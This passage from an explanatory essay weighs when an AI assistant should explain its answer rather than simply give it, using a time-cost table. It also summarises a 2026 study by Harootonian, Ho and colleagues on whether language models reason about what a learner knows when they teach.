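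If different people need different help, a lot depends on how well the assistant can tell them apart. Suppose 100 people ask for the same formula. Twenty of them will face five variations each, and the other eighty will face none. With the earlier costs of ten minutes for an explanation and four minutes saved per variation, the totals are:

| Who gets an explanation | Minutes spent | Minutes saved | Balance |
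|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everybody | 1,000 | 400 | −600 |
| Those the assistant picks, if it judges 80% of people correctly | 320 | 320 | 0 |
| Exactly the right twenty | 200 | 400 | +200 |
| Everybody, but only one half-minute sentence that saves half as much | 50 | 200 | +150 |

If 20 out of 100 users need an explanation, an assistant that judges this correctly for four users in five will explain to 16 of them, but also to 16 of the 80 who don't need it. Overall, it does no better than an assistant that never explains. Giving everyone one sentence of explanation does almost as well as perfect judgement, but a penalty on length can train an assistant to leave that sentence out.

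In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested part of the judgement an assistant would need. To mentalize is to reason about what is in someone else's mind. The researchers gave 12 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a task psychologists had already used with people. A learner moves down a network of circles and collects the points in each one, but knows only some of the links between the circles. The model sees the whole network and the path the learner took, and can reveal one link.

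In one example from the instructions, the learner collects 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 4. The second-to-last circle also links to a circle worth 3. The learner evidently doesn't know about that link, or they would have taken it, so revealing it raises the total to 6. Revealing a link to a circle worth 0 would not change the total.

An ideal teacher applies this reasoning to everything the learner might know. The value of revealing link $x$ is:

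$$U(x) = \sum_{K} P(K \mid \text{path})\,\big[V(K + x) - V(K)\big]$$

Here $K$ is a possible set of links that the learner knows, $P(K \mid \text{path})$ is the probability of that set given the path they took, and $V$ is the most points they could collect with the links they know. A simpler teacher could ignore the learner and reveal whichever link joins the circles with the most points.

Most of the models scored close to the ideal teacher, and its formula fitted their choices better than the lazy rule or the researchers' other alternatives. People were more divided. Some reasoned about the learner, and others used the lazy rule. The models' results are encouraging, but Harootonian and colleagues caution that a model could have learned shortcuts that produce the same choices without representing what the learner knows.

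They also tried to improve the teaching by having the teacher first mark three links that the learner probably didn't know. People who had practised this way taught better afterwards. The models marked sensible links too, but their later teaching didn't reliably improve and sometimes got worse. So telling an assistant to consider what the user knows won't necessarily lead to better help. The instructions that helped Claude Opus 4.8 in the TutorMoments benchmark covered when to support and when to challenge. Such instructions may help a model more than a prompt to think about the learner.

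The network task is also much easier than judging a real request. The model is given the learner's goal and the fact that the learner took the best path they could see. Someone who types "fix this formula" reveals far less, and an accountant and a beginner might type the same words. Even a perfect estimate of what the user knows wouldn't show whether they want to learn or will face the problem again.

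The assistant can ask, which takes a few seconds, or it can use what it remembers of earlier conversations. A user who asks about dollar signs for the fourth time has already met three variations. If the explanation takes ten minutes and saves four on each variation, giving it at the start would by now have saved more time than it took.
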